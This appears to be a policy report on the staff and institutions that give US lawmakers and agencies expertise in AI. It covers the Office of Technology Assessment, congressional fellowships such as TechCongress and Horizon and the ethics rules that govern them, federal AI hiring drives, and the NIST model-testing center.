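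OTA took most of a decade to win both parties' trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working in the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept the office out of party disputes. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. This history comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026).

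Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had promised a smaller government. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year. At the time, the office cost $22 million a year and had about 140 permanent staff.

People who want OTA back disagree about why it closed. Max Moran considers it a great success and thinks conservatives shut it because it gave lawmakers a source of information other than industry. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps OTA's archive, thinks it closed because too few members used it. The Center for Study of Responsive Law reports that Robert Filner, a Democratic congressman at the time, said Gingrich needed something to cut and OTA lacked political support. These explanations are fairly compatible, because OTA worked mostly for committee leaders and so had few defenders among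 ordinary members when a new majority wanted to cut spending.

### The 2026 proposals to rebuild it

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with Beyer, Casten, Bill Foster and Obernolte to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and it could borrow scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). The bill specifies no funding amount. It lapses in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

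Three weeks later, a coalition that included the Foundation for American Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The signatories disagree about how to govern AI, but in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) they argue that Congress has to decide on export controls, state AI laws and power for data centers while relying on what companies and federal agencies choose to tell it. Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. They suggest the spending bill due in December as the first opportunity.

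Similar efforts have failed before. In May 2019, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) (Behrens, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, 2019), but Congress did not enact the funding. A bipartisan bill that September would have let every member of Congress request an assessment (Martin, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*, 2019), but it also failed. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, according to the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

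One objection is cost. GAO spends about $221,000 on pay and benefits per full-time equivalent. At that rate $6 million would pay for 27 people and $20 million for about 90, leaving nothing for premises or outside experts. Zach Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation and signed the letter, told Transformer that an equivalent of the old OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year, so the $20 million is better understood as a first installment. Even $100 million would be only 1.4% of the legislative branch's budget. But many voters believe Congress already has too many staff, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out, and few politicians want to argue otherwise.

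Duplication is the more serious objection. GAO's chief scientist argued in The Hill that GAO already does this work and had hired more than 140 people for it since 2019. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, studied six kinds of scientific support for Congress and found gaps in four. It considered a new agency but recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office. GAO says it has since largely closed the gaps. Its evidence is mostly a list of its own products, which shows that it does more than before but not whether members of Congress get what they need.

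Supporters of a new office reply that the existing agencies have other jobs. GAO mostly evaluates existing programs, and CRS has to cover every subject before Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, GAO was described as still far from filling OTA's place, though the GAO team was then less than a year old. Kosar calls today's team "better than nothing". The bill would require the new office to coordinate with both agencies to limit overlap.

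Two drafts from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, published in July 2026, address Congress's access to technology expertise. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team permanent by law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. Both cover technology in general, not just AI, and the commission's own interest is biotechnology.

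The worry about partisanship comes from OTA's early years. An evenly divided board helped, but only after it stopped interfering in hiring. The new bill has four Democratic sponsors and one Republican, although the coalition behind the letter is more politically balanced. Leaving the work at GAO is also politically risky, because its technology analysts can lose their jobs in a dispute that has nothing to do with technology. GAO investigates whether presidents unlawfully withhold money that Congress has appropriated, and the House committee's 2027 bill would stop it from suing over this without Congress's approval.

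I find the case for more staff stronger than the case for a separate office.

A larger GAO team could begin work sooner than a new office, which would spend its first years hiring and earning trust, as OTA did. But GAO's recent budgets give little reason to expect a larger team.

### The European and British parliaments

Members of the European Parliament use an allowance to hire their own assistants. The political groups employ policy advisers, and each committee has a secretariat. The Parliament's Research Service has a few hundred staff covering all subjects and writes briefings on draft laws, including the AI Act.

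Officials in the Research Service also run the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of members from several committees who choose topics for study. Outside researchers write many of the studies under contract, so the panel can cover a subject without employing a specialist in it. In December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, the panel decided to launch a center on AI.

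After the AI Act passed, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties formed a joint group to monitor how the Commission applies it. Its members can question the AI Office about delays or weak enforcement. Like the House caucus, the group consists of elected members, and it appears to rely on existing assistants and committee officials.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised both houses since 1989. Its small team of advisers writes short briefings, which outside experts review. Doctoral students join the team for about three months at a time. POST has published on AI several times since 2022, but its advisers also cover health, energy and the environment.

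Select committees run the longer inquiries. The House of Commons science committee opened one on the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and finished it in May 2024. These committees have a handful of permanent staff, who move between subjects as inquiries end, and can bring in academics as part-time advisers. This gives Parliament access to expertise without creating many AI posts.

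Germany kept the kind of office that Congress closed. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract for the Bundestag. The office delivered a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, one of the first for any parliament, according to Transformer.

### American state legislatures

State legislatures have far more AI bills than Congress and usually fewer people to read them. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and staff of both parties, found AI bills in at least 25 states in 2023 and in all 50 in 2025. By the middle of 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, an average of about 28 per state, according to Transformer. Many cover a narrow topic, such as deepfakes in elections, and several states often consider nearly identical bills.

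There is no public count of the state staff who can assess these bills. Total staff averaged roughly 1,250 in full-time legislatures such as California's and 160 in the smallest part-time ones, according to NCSL figures that are about a decade old. In some states, ordinary members have no personal aide. A central office drafts the bills, and the same few analysts may handle AI, insurance and water rights during a session of two or three months.

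Virginia has a more permanent body, a joint commission on technology and science that dates from the 1990s and studies bills between sessions. Most states have instead used temporary task forces, which, like the House's, bring members together without necessarily adding staff.

Organizations that serve many states make up for some of this. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracks AI bills, answers legislators' questions and runs a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, has led a working group where lawmakers from many states compare drafts. One specialist at NCSL can help dozens of legislatures, so staff numbers in the states understate the expertise available to them. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since a weak definition in one bill can be copied into others.

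### What legislators know about AI

No published survey appears to test what members of Congress or their aides know about AI. The nearest evidence comes from state and local government, and most of it doesn't measure knowledge of AI.

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, and about 500 responded each time. Most served in cities, towns and counties, which have smaller staffs than Congress. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These were self-assessments, and people who know little about a subject can misjudge how little they know.

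In an experiment with The Future Society, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed material on AI policy to more than 7,000 state legislators and recorded who opened the links. Stories about AI drew at least as much interest as expert information did. The results show what gets a legislative office's attention, but not how well the office understands the material.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators' offices could tell AI-written emails from human ones. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The offices answered the GPT-3 emails almost as often as the students' emails, with a gap of less than two percentage points. Most offices probably could not tell the difference, though some may have replied to any email that seemed to come from a constituent.

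## Fellowships that place technologists in Congress

A congressional office that cannot afford a technology specialist can sometimes host one for about a year through a fellowship such as TechCongress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, runs a larger program, though only some of its fellows go to Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and added a small class of AI fellows in 2023.

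There are few fellows, but personal offices in the House appear to have no full-time AI aides, so even a fellow who spends half the week on AI may be the office's main source of expertise on it.

### Application and selection

TechCongress recruits early-career fellows, who have two to six years of experience after their first degree, and senior fellows, who have at least eight. Graduate study counts as experience, but internships do not. Applicants must be US citizens or qualify for DACA, the program for people who came to the country as children without legal status. They don't need a security clearance or a background in government.

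Each applicant submits two essays, a policy memo and a résumé without a name or photograph. Staff read all of these without knowing who wrote them. A 20-minute interview, a 45-minute interview and reference checks follow, and the whole process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants may use AI, but Khan warns in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that staff notice when a language model has answered the personal questions.

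Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It says it values ability and knowledge more than formal credentials, and its fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. These details come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a repost of Horizon's call for its 2027 class.

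TechCongress has also widened its idea of a technologist. In its first years it looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering, and it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists. For 2027 it hopes to find one or two fellows who know about climate and energy, the delivery of government services, or how the government funds science.

### Training and matching

TechCongress fellows start in January with three weeks of classes on how bills move, how committees divide their work and how to write memos and oversight letters. They also visit academics, advocacy groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks looking for a congressional office to work in. TechCongress arranges meetings and gives advice, but the fellow and the office choose each other. Some committees that handle classified material are reluctant to take fellows.

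Horizon trains its fellows part-time and online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. The training ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they interview with possible hosts, and most receive more than one offer. They usually start work in the summer.

Neither program can respond quickly to events. An engineer who decided to work in Congress after reading about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 had already missed TechCongress's June deadline and would have to wait for the class that starts in January 2028. Horizon was taking applications until 30 August for placements that begin in summer 2027. Its faster program for experienced people places them only in the executive branch.

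### Pay and supervision

| Program and grade | Pay, annual rate | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 class | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Horizon fellow, 2027 class | $130,000 | 12 months, renewable |
| Horizon senior fellow, 2027 class | $190,000 or more | 12 months, renewable |
| TechCongress senior fellow, 2026 class | $96,720 | 12 months, plus an optional month |

The Binghamton repost gives Horizon's figures, and *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* gives the TechCongress stipend. A junior Horizon fellow who leaves after six months earns half the annual rate. Junior fellows can work only in think tanks, so every Horizon fellow in Congress is in one of the two higher grades.

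Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. It has raised its pay sharply. It offered fellows $113,000 and junior fellows $75,000 for the 2026 class, according to Effective Altruism's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. TechCongress reimburses up to $425 a month for health care and makes smaller payments for moving, travel and training, plus $500 for work clothes.

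These salaries are high by congressional standards. If a House member had spent the whole 2023 office budget of roughly $1.8 million on 18 permanent staff, the average salary would have been about $100,000. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 probably earns more than most aides in the same office, and more than the office could pay to keep the fellow on.

The host office supervises the fellow. Most fellows read bills, meet interest groups and advise other staff, and some help organize hearings or draft oversight letters. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* also lists writing legislation among the duties. Fellows generally don't build software, though one member of the 2026 class is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernize how it tracks its proceedings.

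### What the House allows

Since 1977, the House has barred members from running their offices on private money. An ethics committee soon decided that the ban also covered free labor. The committee made an exception for fellowships that mainly serve the participant's education and give no special interest an undue advantage, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022).

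The main conditions come from a letter that the House Ethics Committee sent to all members in 1990. An organization independent of the office must run the program and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members can choose their fellows, but neither they nor their aides may raise money for a program that places fellows in their own office. The office may not give a fellow work that benefits the sponsor, directly or indirectly, apart from what the fellow learns. The manual gives the example of a drug company that keeps paying a scientist who spends a year with the House Science Committee. The committee may accept the scientist's help, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

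The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education program whose usual employer keeps paying them. Someone three years out of college on a TechCongress stipend doesn't quite fit that definition. They may be closer to the manual's definition of an intern, which covers temporary workers who have educational goals and a sponsor. The distinction matters little in practice because much the same conditions apply to both.

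Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and the ethics committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against them. It recommends that offices get fellows to promise good conduct before they start. Some criminal laws apply to these fellows directly, including a ban on representing anyone before a federal agency. The member may also be responsible for what a fellow does in the member's name.

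Committees have another reason to take fellows. The Speaker caps the number of employees on each committee, and fellows don't count toward the cap, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook*. The House cannot reimburse fellows' expenses, so the sponsor usually has to cover them, unless the committee's chair pays personally.

In a 1997 case that fell outside the exception, investigators found that an employee of an outside organization had regularly advised Newt Gingrich, then Speaker, on urban issues and had often attended official meetings. They warned members not to let outsiders replace or supplement official staff, but brought no charge because the practice had already stopped.

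### What the Senate allows

The Senate has the same ban on private support and the same exception for education, but its written rules are more detailed. The supervising senator must decide whether the program mainly educates the fellow or mainly does the office's work. A fellow who gets most of their funding from a single company, person or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

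Anyone who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a calendar year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If someone works in the office for more than four weeks and is paid by an outside organization, their supervisor must report the source and rate of pay when they start, after each quarter and when they leave. The rule, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, exempts people who normally work under eight hours a week.

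These reports are public. A fellow who stays more than 60 days must also disclose personal finances if their pay reaches a threshold ($150,160 in 2025). A Horizon senior fellow's pay would be well above that, but a fellow earning $130,000 would not reach it on salary alone.

The House has no equivalent of the supervisor's report. *Congress* (2016), an open letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and five other organizations, asked the House to require one. POGO had found significant conflicts of interest among Senate fellows and argued that nobody could run the same check on the House. The fellowship chapter of the 2022 House manual still does not require offices to publish who pays their fellows.

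### Where the rules fit AI fellowships badly

It is hard to say when a fellow is mainly learning. TechCongress describes its senior fellowship as primarily educational, and Khan compares it to a master's degree in Congress, but TechCongress also tells applicants that fellows operate much like regular staff. Both descriptions may be accurate, since junior aides also learn on the job. But an office that relies on a new fellow every year to cover AI is using the program as a source of labor. In the Senate, the senator who benefits from a fellow's work also has to judge whether the fellow is mainly learning.

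The rule against working on a sponsor's interests is also clearer for a drug company than for a charity. A nonprofit that exists to improve AI policy has no product to sell, but it and its donors may still have views on AI legislation. POGO considers this rule the most important because it stops sponsors from using fellowships to lobby indirectly.

The AAAS class of 2023, called the Rapid Response Cohort in AI, placed six AI specialists in Congress for a year with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. If those companies supplied most of the money, the Senate guidance would seem to keep the fellows away from questions that affect the AI industry, which were the reason for the program. This might depend on how AAAS pooled the companies' money with its own. The posts lasted only a year, so they did not by themselves add to the workforce after 2024.

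### TechCongress has shrunk since 2023

TechCongress grew mostly before ChatGPT's release. It placed two fellows in 2016, ten in 2019 and 16 in 2020. It placed 20 a year in 2022 and 2023, in two classes of ten each year, according to the names in TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. The Knight Foundation, a charity that mainly supports journalism, put $2.5 million into expanding the program in 2022. The intake fell to 13 after 2023.

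| Year | TechCongress fellows | With AI in their listed subjects | Horizon fellows, all hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | | |
| 2023 | 20 | | |
| 2024 | 13 | 6 | |
| 2025 | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| 2026 | 15 | 9 | 35 |

An empty cell means the figure is missing. TechCongress probably had only one class in 2024, because the number of fellows it had placed rose by 28, from 95 by mid-2023 to 123 by June 2025, and the 2024 and 2025 classes account for 27 of them.

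TechCongress wanted 20 fellows for its 2026 class and got 15. At one point it took applications for that class on a rolling basis without advertising widely, perhaps because it still had places to fill. By June 2026 it had placed nearly 140 people in all.

Even so, the number working on AI has risen. The AI column counts fellows for whom TechCongress mentioned AI in its announcements of the 2024 (*Where They're Serving*), 2025 and 2026 classes. The count is only a rough guide to how much AI work they do. It includes a fellow with the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee who also covers intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance. It leaves out a fellow who works on export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, because the announcement doesn't mention AI. That fellow may well spend more time on AI chips than some of the nine spend on AI.

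The table also excludes TechCongress's one-time AI Safety Fellowship, which placed people in the executive branch.

### Horizon has grown

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2026 class is its largest, with 35 people, up from 27 in 2025. Horizon reported in a January 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, that more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022. The 2026 class was still in training then, so if all 35 found hosts, the total is now at least 115.

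Horizon also reports that it has helped more than 150 people into policy work. That figure covers more than the fellowship, because Horizon gives career advice, helps employers find candidates and runs a part-time "career accelerator" with mentoring and grants. It could include someone who found a think-tank job after a few advice sessions, who was never a Horizon fellow and may already have worked in AI policy.

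Most Horizon fellows work on AI or biotechnology. Their hosts have included the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, the departments of Commerce and State, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation. It is unclear how many of the 35 work in Congress, because Horizon doesn't break the total down by branch in its call for applicants or its job notice.

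Shortly before Horizon's first class, Open Philanthropy, which has also funded Horizon, ran a similar Technology Policy Fellowship. The 15 people in the first class also worked on AI or biosecurity in agencies, Congress and think tanks.

### How many fellows are in post at once

If a program takes the same number of people every year, the number serving at any time equals the yearly intake multiplied by the term in years. With 35 fellows a year, Horizon would have 35 serving at any time if everyone stayed one year, and 70 if everyone stayed two.

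The number of fellows serving at once cannot have reached 70 yet, because the 2025 class was smaller. Even if every fellow from both classes stayed for two years, the total would be 62 (27 plus 35). The real number is lower because some fellows leave after one term and junior fellows usually stay for six months.

All 15 TechCongress fellows are in Washington from January to October. The eight early-career fellows can then leave, while the seven senior fellows stay until December. Excluding the six weeks of classes and interviews, the fellows together provide their host offices with about 12 years of full-time work. Much of that time goes to subjects other than AI.

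If a third of Horizon's 2026 class works in Congress, which is a guess based on its three tracks, that is about 12 people. Adding TechCongress's 15 gives about 27 fellows. House members can employ up to 7,830 permanent staff in total, and House committees employed 1,170 people in 2023, which makes about 9,000. The fellows would equal about 0.3% of that number, and less if the Senate's several thousand staff were included.

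Most of those 9,000 people, however, do not work on technology. The fellows make up a much larger share of the people who can read a technical paper on AI and explain it to a member of Congress, though nobody has counted that group.

### Who stays after the fellowship

A fellowship adds to the workforce for longer if the fellow then moves into a permanent job in government or policy. TechCongress holds a session on finding work halfway through the term and later offers free meetings with a career coach.

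TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. The total of 130 is hard to reconcile with the 123 that TechCongress reported in June, because no new class had started in between. With 123 as the total, the rate is 28%.

TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni serving as staffers, but it got that number by adding five new hires to the 30 alumni who had ever become staffers. Some of those 30 have probably left Congress since, so the number of former fellows now working there is unknown but almost certainly below 35.

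Five of the 14 fellows in the class of 2025 moved into congressional jobs, an above-average share. Four of them stayed where they had been placed. One of the four, Rahul Hebbar, worked on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and then joined its permanent staff as a professional staff member. The committee took another fellow on export controls in 2026.

The fifth, Connor Sandagata, had worked on AI and science policy for Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming hired Sandagata to cover AI, export controls and data center permits. Rounds took another fellow, so his office's AI portfolio passed from one temporary worker to the next.

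Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* used payroll records to find that since 2009 only 13% of House interns have stayed in the House or returned to it. TechCongress's rate of 27% is about twice as high, but its fellows are older and more experienced than most interns, and it also counts jobs in the Senate.

Other fellows leave Congress but stay in AI policy. TechCongress estimates that about a third of its alumni work in the legislative or executive branch, a third in think tanks and other nonprofits, and a third in industry, mostly in policy roles.

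Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. This measure is much broader than the one behind TechCongress's 27%, because it covers agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. By Horizon's measure, TechCongress's figure would be at least two-thirds, and close to 100% if policy jobs in industry counted.

Tight budgets probably limit how many fellows move into permanent jobs. An office needs a vacancy and the money to fill it, and House office budgets have been flat since 2023, according to Awan. Permanent entry-level posts in the House fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, while offices hired more interns. A fellow whom the office doesn't have to pay suits a tight budget better than a new employee does.

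If 27% of each class of 15 fellows took staff jobs in Congress, about four would join each year. Assuming they stayed for three years on average, Congress would employ about 12 former fellows at any time, not far below the 15 current fellows.

### Weak points of the model

Fellows leave just as they become useful. An early-career TechCongress fellow spends about eight and a half months in an office, while a bill can take the full two years of a Congress and still fail. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely pass legislation during their fellowship, and it prefers to judge them by what they learn. A Horizon fellow who starts in the summer of an election year has about six months before a new Congress reorganizes the committees, possibly under the other party's control.

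The posts also depend on donors, and if a donor withdraws, the host office has no budget line to replace the money. At 2027 rates, pay and stipends for 35 Horizon fellows on the middle grade would cost about $5.3 million a year, excluding the cost of running the program. Money also limits growth, but in January 2026 Horizon said its own staff capacity was the biggest limit.

Congress has tried a fellowship that relies less on private donors. Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress and the Defense Department run together, into the defense bill for 2020. They modeled it on TechCongress, and its first full class of recent science and engineering graduates was due in fall 2021, according to TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). The drawback is that the Defense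 Department helps supply fellows to Congress, which oversees it.

Offices have to want a fellow, so fellows tend to go to those already interested in technology. Of the 137 placements that TechCongress has listed since 2016, 22 were with five senators. Democrats Mark Warner and Ron Wyden each had five fellows, while Republicans Bill Cassidy and Lummis and Democrat Brian Schatz each had four. In 2026, 10 of the 15 fellows joined an office or committee that had hosted one before.

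Repeat hosting is partly a good sign, since an office that found its fellow useless probably wouldn't ask for another. It also doesn't favor one party much. In 2025 TechCongress placed seven fellows with Republicans and seven with Democrats. But a member who has never thought about AI, and whose vote counts as much as Warner's, is unlikely to interview a fellow.

The evidence that fellows improve policy comes almost entirely from the fellowship programs, which need good results to attract applicants and donors. TechCongress lists bills and hearings that its fellows supported, including a 2023 bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would have made companies assess the effects of their AI systems. The bill did not become law, and because several aides usually work on a bill, it is hard to tell what the fellow contributed. A fairer test would compare offices that hosted a fellow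 with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

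## Fellows and technical hires in US executive agencies

Executive agencies have more ways than congressional offices to bring in people who understand AI. They can borrow a researcher from a university, hire an engineer through a shortened process, or take a fellow from a government-run program. Many of these people build AI tools for their agency rather than work on AI policy, but the official hiring figures don't separate the two groups.

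### Borrowing staff from outside government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow people from outside the federal government without the usual hiring process. Agencies typically want technical expertise or help with an urgent policy problem, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. USGS's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance* lists the possible lenders as state, local and tribal governments, accredited American universities, federally funded research centers and "other" eligible organizations. Nonprofits can qualify in the "other" category. Each agency has decided which nonprofits qualify since 1997; before that, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, decided.

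A researcher on loan to a federal agency can stay on their employer's payroll or take a temporary federal appointment. The assignment is limited to two years, though the head of the agency can extend it, according to the text of *5 USC 3372* on OpenJurist. *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, an archived OPM guide, limits extensions of appointments to two more years.

The agency and the organization lending the employee negotiate who pays. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*, the side that benefits more should pay more, and the Service may pay all, some or none of the cost. OES, a research team at the General Services Administration (GSA), has made all three kinds of agreement. An academic on sabbatical, for example, may cost the agency nothing. A nonprofit that the agency accepts as eligible could also pay a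 fellow's whole salary, which would suit Horizon's placements in agencies.

The Act's text doesn't support press accounts of AI fellowships that describe it as covering congressional offices too. Its definition of a federal agency, in the version published by GovInfo, covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a short list of legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. OPM can add "similar agencies", but a senator's office or a House committee would be hard to classify as one. The Congressional Research Service could borrow a professor under the Act because it is part of the Library of Congress, while a senator has to rely on the ethics rules' exception for educational fellowships.

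### Shortened hiring and government fellowships

Federal agencies normally have to rate and rank job applicants. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) let them skip this step for AI jobs in six occupations, including computer scientist, data scientist and management analyst. Over the next few months, about 30% of the government's advertisements for AI-related jobs used this authority, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden. OPM also let agencies hire temporary staff for up to four years to carry out Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Neither change did much about pay, and the task force conceded that the government could not match what private companies paid for technical jobs.

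GSA also runs two fellowships. Presidential Innovation Fellows are senior technologists who spend a year advising an agency on a project the agency proposed. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and is designed to move them into permanent federal jobs afterward. By contrast, only about 27% of TechCongress fellows have become congressional staff.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows program was shrinking before ChatGPT's release. *Passion and Purpose* (Di Frances, 2020) introduced 34 fellows for 2021. The next class had 25 (GSA, 2022), and the one after that had 20 (GSA, *New Presidential Innovation Fellows Will Design Lasting, Impactful Solutions for Government Services*, 2023). In 2024 GSA took a regular class of 21 and planned an additional one for AI (GSA, *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*). The task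 force expected a total of 34 fellows that year.

### The hiring drive that began in October 2023

Biden's order started what the administration called the AI Talent Surge. Within two weeks, the two GSA fellowships had received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles, or about 29 for each of the 86 AI-related places planned for 2024.

The task force published the first count of hires in April 2024. Later counts came from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) and from OPM (2024).

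| Hires since 30 October 2023 | Date | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 172 | 31 March 2024 | AI and "AI-enabling" roles, including fellows | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| Over 200 | July 2024 | All hires in the drive, including fellows and the Homeland Security Department's AI Corps | White House |
| Over 250 | November 2024 | "AI practitioners" | OPM |

The hiring target is less clear than the number of hires. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* measured the first 200 hires against a goal of 500 by the end of September 2025. But the task force had planned more than 500 hires on top of the 172 already made and 72 due that summer, for a total of at least 744. By November 2024, the drive had therefore reached half of the lower target or about a third of the higher one. The plan left out the Defense Department, which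 expected to hire over 9,000 people into AI and AI-enabling roles by fiscal 2025 and probably defined those roles much more broadly.

Some of the 250 hires would have happened without the order. The National Science Foundation (2024) estimated that there were about 1,000 federal job postings focused on AI a year in recent years. The agencies also reported their own hires to the task force, and the term "AI-enabling" is broad enough to include recruiters.

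### Policy staff and tool builders

The task force wanted people to help agencies use AI, to make and enforce rules for it, and to support research. Only those who work on the rules clearly belong to the AI policy workforce. The jobs the task force listed range from data scientists, software engineers and product managers to economists who study AI's effects on society and lawyers who protect privacy and civil rights. There is no public breakdown of the hires by job or purpose.

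The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps was mainly for people who build AI systems. The department planned to recruit 50 technologists to apply AI to air travel, border security, cyber defense and the fight against child sexual abuse. If it filled every post, the corps made up about a fifth of the 250 hires but included few policy staff.

Other roles are harder to classify. The White House mentioned new hires who were writing policy on the government's own use of AI, and these people count as AI policy staff. The chief AI officers whom agencies had to appoint from 2024 arguably count too, since they help decide which uses an agency allows. But they also promote the technology inside the agency.

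If the drive had split its 250 hires equally among the three purposes, about 80 would have worked on rules. I suspect the real number was lower, because most of the administration's examples were about using AI.

### The losses of 2025

In February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the administration dismissed probationary and short-term workers, including some Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to a WIRED report cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. Probationary employees are recent hires, usually in their first year, with weaker protection against dismissal. If the counts in the table are comparable, roughly 80 of the 250 people hired by November 2024 joined after March, so they had served less than a year by February. Nobody has published how many of them lost their jobs.

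The administration also closed 18F, a GSA consulting office that helped agencies with technology, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The Digital Service employed more than 200 people in April 2024. Almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the government during 2025, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

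That is about 80 times the number of people the hiring drive had brought in, but it is a poor measure of what happened to AI policy. Most of the 20,000 probably ran networks, databases and other ordinary systems. The 18F office and the Digital Service mainly improved public services, so most of their staff had not been part of the AI policy workforce.

The hiring drive was easy to undo because it rested on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked without needing Congress. The four-year temporary posts were especially vulnerable because their purpose was to carry out that order.

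Posts in an established program that leads to permanent jobs may have lasted better. The US Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so most of that class must have started in 2024, under Biden.

### What the administration rebuilt

By the end of 2025 the Trump administration was recruiting technologists again. It launched the US Tech Force for early-career technologists in December and relaxed degree requirements for technical jobs. In April 2026 GSA announced 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows, who are spread across ten agencies for a year. The class is half the size of the one planned for 2024.

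Few of the 17 seem to work on AI policy, judging by the offices that FedScoop lists. Three are in the State Department's consular bureau and three in the cybersecurity agency's main division. Others work on geothermal energy, nuclear energy, fisheries, health insurance and bridges. The most likely to work on AI policy are two fellows at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one in the Energy Department's policy office and one in the Department of Veterans Affairs office that includes its chief AI officer. But these four may instead be building tools or training staff. The fellows' projects that GSA gives as examples include one to speed up permits with AI software and one to prepare Veterans Affairs employees to use AI.

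### The center that tests advanced models

The executive branch staff whose work bears most directly on catastrophic risk are at a small center within NIST. The Biden administration created the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and that NIST laid off 73 people around that time. The page includes a machine-written summary, so its figures may be unreliable, and it's unclear how many of the 73 worked at the institute.

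In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI.

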